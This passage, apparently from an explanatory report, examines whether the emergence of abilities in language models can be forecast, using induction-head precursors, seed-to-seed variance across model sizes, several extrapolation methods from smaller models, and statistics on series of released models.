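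The lead between alarm and event turned out to vary with the speed of training, so it could not be fixed at 975 steps. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe therefore looked at all 80 runs with a usable alarm and found that the alarm typically came 84.3 per cent of the way to the event. Under the new rule, the event comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step (1 ÷ 0.843), with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times to allow for variation.

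Suppose the alarm sounds at step 5,500 in a network with the original settings and at step 11,500 in one with half the learning rate. The table compares the two rules' estimates of when the ability would appear, based on the typical lead in each case.

| | Original learning rate | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5,500 | 11,500 |
| Forecast from the fixed lead | 6,325 to 6,625 | 12,325 to 12,625 |
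| Best guess from the 1.19 rule | 6,545 | 13,685 |
| Range from the 1.19 rule | 6,105 to 7,480 | 12,765 to 15,640 |
| Typical event | 6,475 | about 13,700 |

The fixed lead gives a more precise forecast at the original learning rate, but its forecast is more than 1,000 steps too early at the lower one. The 1.19 rule works at both rates, but its range is much wider. At the original rate, that range covers 1,375 steps, not much less than the 1,750 steps between the fastest and slowest of the 30 networks.

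In a third blind test, at another new learning rate, the event fell within the range in all 5 runs. This was an easy test, because Howe had made the range wide enough to cover all 80 earlier runs. More impressively, the actual ratios in the five runs were all between 1.16 and 1.23.

No one knows why the alarm comes about 84 per cent of the way. Some of the regularity is probably to be expected, since slower training delays every stage of learning. Howe suggests that competition from other things the network could be learning also affects when the two heads form.

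### A language designed to cause false alarms

The networks trained without repetition were easy to rule out because they never formed a previous-token head. Howe therefore built a "trap" language, in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one. A previous-token head is useful in this language even when no sequence repeats.

Howe trained ten networks that could not acquire induction, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. An attention head required for induction may form for another reason, without induction following.

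Howe fixed the problem by requiring two signs at the same evaluation: a previous-token head and a small improvement in copying. Neither was reliable alone. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the model acquired the ability, the alarm had a rank correlation of 1.000 and went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared.

Since the previous-token head can form early in this language, the timing of the combined alarm probably comes from the copying score. This is puzzling, because early copying in the simpler language had almost no relation to when the ability arrived (a rank correlation of −0.03). Dependence on the copying score also suggests that the combined alarm partly detects the first traces of the ability itself. Still, the combined alarm's warning of 1,900 steps is longer than the warning from the previous-token head in the simpler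 language.

Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both languages, using the combined alarm for the trap language. That is a good record, but 33 runs are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. If the actual false-alarm rate were 9 per cent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 33 runs.

### Forecasting from the training settings

Developers can estimate when induction heads will form before training even begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

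updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling B, the number of text passages in a batch, cuts the number of updates (training steps) by about 23 per cent. Doubling C, the number of tokens in each passage, cuts it by about 35 per cent. Model size made no significant difference.

Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. But the models' batches ranged from about 500 tokens to 2 million, and over such a wide range even a rough formula can produce a high correlation. For the Pythia models, where B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 400 steps. Howe found almost no sign of induction in them at step 512, so its prediction is at least a fifth too early, even though Aoyama and colleagues used six Pythia models to help fit it.

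The formula may be less accurate for the OLMo models. Aoyama and colleagues expected OLMo's induction heads to have formed before the earliest checkpoint they considered, at 4 billion tokens. Howe found that a first-generation OLMo model reached the 2-nat threshold between 8 and 12 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction circuit in a later OLMo model to the checkpoint at 23 billion tokens. Some of the gap may be due to the studies' different definitions of the event. It may also arise because the formula leaves out the learning rate, which was the same for all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves.

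The formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings, so it cannot explain why one of Howe's 30 networks was faster than another. A developer could use the formula to decide when to start measuring closely, then use the previous-token head to update the forecast for the run in progress.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 models on text with controlled repetition to test whether induction heads form at all. When a tenth of the tokens had already occurred in the passage, the heads formed if at least 30 per cent of those repeats were followed by the same token as before, but not if only 20 per cent were. When only 10 per cent of repeats were followed by the same token, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Developers designing blocked runs may therefore not need to remove every repetition.

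### What public checkpoints can and cannot confirm

Public models show the same order. Howe examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints, covering three model sizes. At step 512, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction-head score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, the induction-head score had risen to 0.93. The first-generation OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 when its copying was still below the threshold, and an OLMo-2 model had a score of 0.22 when it could not yet copy at all.

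These checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia models crossed the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000, and the saved checkpoints don't show which crossed first. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, so the suite no longer has the limitation Howe also notes in public suites, that they have only one run per configuration. But the new runs have the same gap between checkpoints.

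In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) nevertheless found a similar rule in public models. Dong fitted a ratio to five Pythia models. Their induction heads reached a score of 0.5 at 1.241 times the training step at which the previous-token head reached that score. When Dong applied the same ratio to six other Pythia models, the median error was 5 per cent. The ratio for an OLMo model was 1.244. Howe's ratio of 1.19 is close, but it measures a different interval because it starts from a lower previous-token score.

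Nobody could have made the forecasts behind Dong's 5 per cent error during training. In Howe's readings, the previous-token head was still below 0.5 at step 512, and the induction heads had formed by step 1,000. Dong had to estimate the crossing times by interpolating between checkpoints. The fairer measure of advance warning is the 12.8 per cent median error of a version that used only an attention score from step 512.

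### A known component, not a loss of stability

Howe's alarm works because researchers already knew how induction heads operate and which part tends to form first. It relies on this known precursor rather than on the kind of fluctuations used to predict a lake's collapse. It measures neither variance nor autocorrelation, and it does not depend on the network recovering more slowly from disturbances.

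A test by Dong supports this reading. Forecasts from the previous-token head had an error of 8.7 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads, which was no better than guessing. If the warning had come from a general change throughout the network, other heads should have shown it too.

Although Dong presents the successful forecasts as a counterexample, they are also compatible with the theory of Lavie and colleagues, who concluded that copying from the previous token begins without any precursor. That theory is about how the previous-token head appears. The forecasts use that abrupt change to predict the next one, so they give no warning of the head's appearance.

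Likewise, the time at which an ability appears can vary randomly across seeds and still be predictable within a run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different times, and some small ones never did. Baherwani concludes in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear in a run. Howe's results show that this is too pessimistic for induction once the first component is in place.

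Baherwani and colleagues also offer a way to look for components behind other abilities. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint where a model could do a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This restored most of the missing performance, though it usually required patterns from several attention heads. The method finds the components only after one model has acquired the ability, but developers could then watch for them in the next model.

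### From small networks to a frontier run

Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the largest models. The main obstacle is that researchers do not know the precursors of most abilities they worry about. Induction heads are among the best-understood parts of language models, and even they are harder to trace in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers.

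The set of induction heads in a circuit can also change after the circuit forms. In three models with about a billion active parameters each, Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those present at the end of training. Of all the heads found at either point, only about a third were present at both. A monitor would therefore have to check every head at every checkpoint, instead of following a fixed list from an earlier model.

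A precursor may also appear without the ability, even in models trained on ordinary text. Dong tested whether Pythia models could learn to label new examples from a few labelled ones. Larger models took about five times as many training steps to acquire this skill as to form induction heads. The 70-million-parameter model formed induction heads but never acquired the skill, so an alarm based on those heads would have been false.

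In another experiment, Dong trained a small Pythia model on plain text for increasing periods before adding repeated passages. The longer the model trained on plain text, the longer induction took to form afterward, and after 3,600 steps of plain text it did not form within the next 4,400 steps. The previous-token head, a precursor of induction, kept growing during the plain-text training even as the network was losing its ability to learn induction. The loss on new text fell smoothly throughout.

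Howe's margins of error come from repeated runs, but a frontier developer usually has only one. The developer could calibrate an alarm on smaller models, but would have to assume that the same ratio applies to the large one. Howe's grokking results are a reason for caution, since thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa.

Developers also lack blocked comparison runs, which leave out the training signal that an ability needs. Howe considers a library of these runs the most practical thing to carry over from this work. Some of them would also include a trap that makes the ability's precursor useful for another purpose. Researchers can block induction because they know it depends on repeated text. For an ability such as breaking into computers, developers could remove text about hacking, but the model might still assemble the skill from ordinary programming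 and networking knowledge, so they could not be sure that the run was blocked.

The warning would also give little notice. If an ability appeared 60 days into a run and the 84 per cent figure still applied, the warning would come on about day 51. The remaining nine days would be enough to tighten security, save extra checkpoints or pause the run, but not to build a test like Zero Energy, which took five months.

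## Differences between runs, model sizes and releases as a warning

When the same small model is trained many times, a few runs can acquire an ability that a typical run acquires only at a larger size. These rare successes are probably the closest thing to an early warning signal across model sizes, but detecting the first ones can take more than a hundred runs, and released models provide no comparable signal.

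### Why variance carries over and autocorrelation does not

Autocorrelation measures how much of a disturbance is left at the next measurement. No disturbance carries over from one model size to the next, because each size is a separate network. Using the same seed doesn't connect them either, because one seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

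Scores listed in order of model size would still be correlated, because larger models usually do better. But ecologists remove trends like this before they calculate autocorrelation.

The variance between runs that differ only in seed shows how much chance affects the outcome, as it would among many copies of one lake under the same conditions. In the standard theory, the variance across many copies of a stable system equals the variance of one copy over a long time, σ²/2α. But finished training runs have no shared resting state, so a wider spread between them is not evidence that any network recovers more slowly. A closer parallel is flickering, in which a system starts to visit a second state before it settles there.

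### Runs that split into successes and failures

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For a second task, they trained 250 networks at each size to count upwards in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

At the smallest size, no network could add the longer numbers. At larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one with accuracy near zero and one with high accuracy. More runs were in the high-accuracy cluster when the networks were larger. The most common accuracy therefore jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs with at least 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

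Someone who trains one network per size can't see this. On the counting task, one seed gave a curve with a sudden jump and another gave a nearly straight line, although the data and settings were the same. The jump appears when networks of two neighbouring sizes happen to fall into different clusters.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. Zhao and colleagues rescored the networks by the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. The two clusters remained on addition, but on counting, the cluster of failures was wider and less distinct by this measure.

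The clusters appeared at smaller sizes than the jump in the most common result, so they could have served as a warning of that jump. But the clusters also appeared abruptly. On addition, highly accurate runs suddenly turned up once the networks had two attention heads per layer, or three layers. (An appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split, so the exact depth is uncertain.) Zhao and colleagues had thought the failing runs might spread out gradually before separating, but they found no such stage. The sizes they tested could hardly have shown one, since a layer can't have more than one head but fewer than two.

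When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose, while the accuracy of the successful runs kept improving. Anyone extrapolating the share of successful runs from the first few widths would have concluded that the ability was disappearing.

Hundreds of full training runs would be far too expensive for a large language model, so Zhao and colleagues started from public Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects. They report 80 such restarts per setting, although an appendix lists only 20 for the larger model.

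| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0 and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means that the model rarely gave a valid answer. The models therefore differ mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Only scores above 25 per cent suggest that a model had also recovered some of its knowledge.

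The clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers. For the smaller model with 10 per cent MMLU data, a single cluster would have produced such a clear split less than once in a thousand times. With 5 per cent MMLU data, nearly every model scored zero on accuracy, which hid clusters that the loss revealed. A continuous score may therefore show a split earlier than a pass rate. The training loss formed one smooth cluster, which suggests that the split is specific to the ability rather than general noise in training.

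This experiment is weaker evidence than the ones on addition and counting. All the restarts of one model shared most of their original weights, so they were less independent than full training runs. It also covered only two model sizes, too few to show whether a split precedes a jump as models grow.

Even after runs diverge, some may never succeed. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, then tested them on sentences where the correct grammatical rule and a simpler shortcut give different answers. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had settled on the shortcut. A growing spread between seeds can therefore mean that some runs are getting worse.

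### How many runs a warning needs

Suppose that failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 0.8. If a share p of the runs succeed, the variance of the scores is

variance = 0.64 × p(1 − p)

The table lists four model sizes with rising success rates. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

| Runs that succeed | Average score | Variance | Most common score | Runs needed |
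|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0 | 149 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.058 | 0 | 29 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.134 | 0 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.154 | 0.8 | 4 |

From the first model size to the third, the variance grows more than tenfold while the most common score stays at zero. The most common score changes only when more than half the runs succeed. A developer who trained one model at each size would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing three failures followed by a success, which would look like an ability appearing suddenly.

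As with repeated attempts at a single problem, variance has little advantage here over counting successes. Low variance can mean either that nearly every run fails or that nearly every run succeeds. Variance is more useful when researchers have a continuous score and don't know in advance what counts as success.

With few runs, the variance estimate is close to useless. If 10 per cent of runs succeed, five runs have a 59 per cent chance of all failing, which gives an estimate of zero. A single success gives 0.128, more than twice the true value. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes this problem in small models trained to imitate larger ones. Some of its runs collapsed while others with the same settings did well, but it had only three to six seeds per setting. One collapse in three runs is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

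The 149 runs needed at a 2 per cent success rate could be affordable if the models are small enough. If each run costs a thousandth as much as the full-size run, together they add about 15 per cent to its cost. If each costs a hundredth as much, they add about 150 per cent.

*PolyPythias* compared public models trained from ten seeds at each size and found generally consistent accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Two runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers, and both had loss spikes during training. Runs like these could raise the variance at that size even when no new ability is close, so a monitor should check for failed training before treating a wide spread between runs as a warning.

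The split that Baherwani and colleagues found in the same models came from a much narrower test, in which the models had to continue one repeated sequence. It disappeared at the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, where all ten models of each size succeeded. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. Ten runs are also too few to detect a rare ability reliably. If an ability appears in one run in ten on average, all ten runs will lack it about 35 per cent of the time.

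### Other forecasts from smaller models

Researchers have tried at least four other ways to predict abilities from weaker models, and none requires training the same model many times. Each can extrapolate only a fairly short distance or needs information that a forecaster may not have.

| Method | Models studied | Tested on | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers | 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters | A 2.4-billion-parameter model on code, dates and film titles | 1.6 times the parameters, or about 2.6 times the computation |
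| Fine-tuning weaker models | Checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model | Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |
| Splitting questions by difficulty | The weaker members of a set of 56 public models | The stronger members, on four multiple-choice tests | Varies by test |
| Finding a loss threshold | More than 30 models trained from scratch | Twelve benchmarks, four of which jumped | None for the first model to cross the threshold |

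#### Sampling many answers

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such rates by having models answer each question repeatedly until they got it right once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. That many attempts give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a success rate of 1 in 33,000.

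They assumed that the success rate follows

success rate = e^(−c/N^k)

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are positive constants. This is the same form that the argument about metrics leads to. They fitted the curve to each question separately on the smaller models, with help from the loss on questions that those models almost never solved. They then forecast the results of the largest model.

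Hu and colleagues emphasise a forecast for writing code that missed by only 0.05 per cent of the true value, but this was the best of four. The other errors were about 3 per cent for code in a second series of models, 1.7 per cent for a task about dates and 19 per cent for guessing films from emojis. The largest model solved at most about 6 per cent of the coding problems, so these tests show that tiny success rates grow predictably, but not that the method can predict a jump to reliable performance.

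The method worked less well on eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five, performance improved faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to tell whether the same was true. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the results on the five accelerating tasks afterwards, but did not predict those results in advance.

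They suggest that a model may have several internal routes to an answer, and that the fastest-improving route takes over as the model grows. This could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose, with N in billions, that one route has c = 7 and k = 0.2, and another has c = 10 and k = 1.

| Parameters | First route succeeds | Second route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.0015% | Practically never |
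| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 1.2% | 37% |

In models with up to 1 billion parameters, nearly all successes come from the first route. A forecaster who extrapolated from these successes would predict a success rate of about 1 per cent at 10 billion parameters, but the true rate would be at least 37 per cent. Sampling more answers from the small models would help only if the forecaster could tell which route produced each success.

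Repeated sampling also needs an easy way to check answers, and it does not suit multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing alone succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides the small improvements that the method is meant to detect.

#### Fine-tuning weaker models

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift the point of appearance further. They measured a model's strength by its loss on its original training text. If E is the loss at which the ability appears and D is the number of fine-tuning examples, then

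E = k × (log D)^b + C

where k, b and C are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

They tested this on MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four when they used all the checkpoints of the smallest model. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. It needed about a quarter of the necessary computation on MMLU and school mathematics, and about half on the other two.

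An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start solving a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. That is only 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. They could not check the forecast because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

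Fine-tuning also requires the forecaster to know which ability to look for and to have examples of it. For a dangerous ability, that means training a model to do the dangerous thing. Snell and colleagues add that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

#### Splitting questions by difficulty

An average score can stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by how well weaker models answered them. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards, and then the overall score jumped.

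One MMLU question shows how a larger model can do worse. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Weaker models tended to overlook the negation and favoured the answer that would be right without it. A model has to understand the question fairly well to make this mistake, and must understand it better still to avoid it.

Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty. They used the same weaker models whose trends they then plotted, so a question that those models happened to guess well counts as easy. Such luck should fade in other models. Wu and Lo did not find the same opposing trends on three tests where performance did not jump, which is some evidence against this explanation.

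To make a forecast, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But they located each jump by eye and fitted the curves only to models below it, whereas a real forecaster would not know where the jump was.

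The forecast also depends on how flexible the curves are. Wu and Lo used a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard questions. More flexible curves forecast poorly. When Wu and Lo moved the cut-off on MMLU to somewhat weaker models, the fifth-degree polynomial failed too.

#### Finding a loss threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance rose above chance at the same training loss, about 2.2, on MMLU, on a similar Chinese exam, and on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Performance on their other eight benchmarks improved from the start.

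The shared threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same mixture of text, split into the same tokens. Du and colleagues also had to train a model past the threshold to find it, because scores were flat until then. Their 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks, so a developer with only those models could not have located the threshold from their scores.

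#### Later tests

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested the wider assumption that performance improves predictably as the loss falls. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable trend in only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, perhaps because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one collection of experiments, not a general success rate, but it is still a good reason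 to check that a trend exists before extrapolating it.

No one seems to have independently tested the other three methods on current models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on harder reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. The original tests all used abilities that eventually appeared, so nobody knows how often these methods would forecast an ability that never appears.

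### Released models as a time series

It is tempting to treat the scores of released models as an ecologist treats weekly samples from a lake, but there are far too few of them. For a series of n measurements with true autocorrelation φ, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√((1 − φ²)/n)

If φ is 0.5, twelve models give a standard error of 0.25, so a 95 per cent range runs from roughly 0 to 1. With 200 measurements, the standard error falls to 0.06. The formula understates the error for the short series, because estimates from few points also tend to be too low. With twelve models, the average estimate would be about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

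A warning requires detecting a change in φ, which is harder still. To show that a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 was not just chance, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst would need about 120 models before the change and 120 after it. At one release a month, collecting that many would take about 20 years.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) shows what the available data look like. Its timeline of language models from 2018 to 2026 has 27 scores, an average of about one every three and a half months, but the gaps are very uneven, and four of the models date from July 2026. The benchmarks also change over that period, and even for a single coding test, some scores come from the developers and others from independent testers.

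Uneven gaps matter because autocorrelation depends on the time between measurements. If φ is 0.5 for measurements a month apart, it is about 0.85 for measurements a week apart and 0.125 for measurements three months apart. If companies started to release models more often, φ would rise as though a tipping point were approaching. This comparison also assumes that the series returns to some level after a disturbance, and AI progress has no obvious level of that kind.

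Developers also change how they train and use their models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training models on the tasks in a test can make progress look more predictable, while adding changes over time that are unrelated to scale. A new way of using a model can also produce a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once users prompted them to work step by step. Nobody could have predicted from the weights of earlier models when someone would think of that prompt.

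The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, removes some of these problems by putting results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

The index is useful for noticing that progress has sped up, but it is a poor source of early warning signals. A line through the best scores so far can never go down, so it leaves out downward fluctuations. Each record also stands until another model beats it, which makes neighbouring values similar even if the models are unrelated.

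Measurement noise distorts the statistics further. If half the variance in a series comes from noise in the tests, a true autocorrelation of 0.5 will look like 0.25. More precise tests would then raise the measured autocorrelation and lower the variance, even if the models had not changed. Noise also makes a single step between models hard to interpret. If each index score had a standard error of two points, a five-point gap between two models would not quite be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

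An index of general ability can also stay on trend while one ability jumps. If a skill makes up one-fiftieth of an average score, going from 0% to 100% on it raises the average by only two percentage points. People worried about a specific danger need a test for that danger, ideally one that gives partial credit, so that scores start to rise before any model can finish the task.
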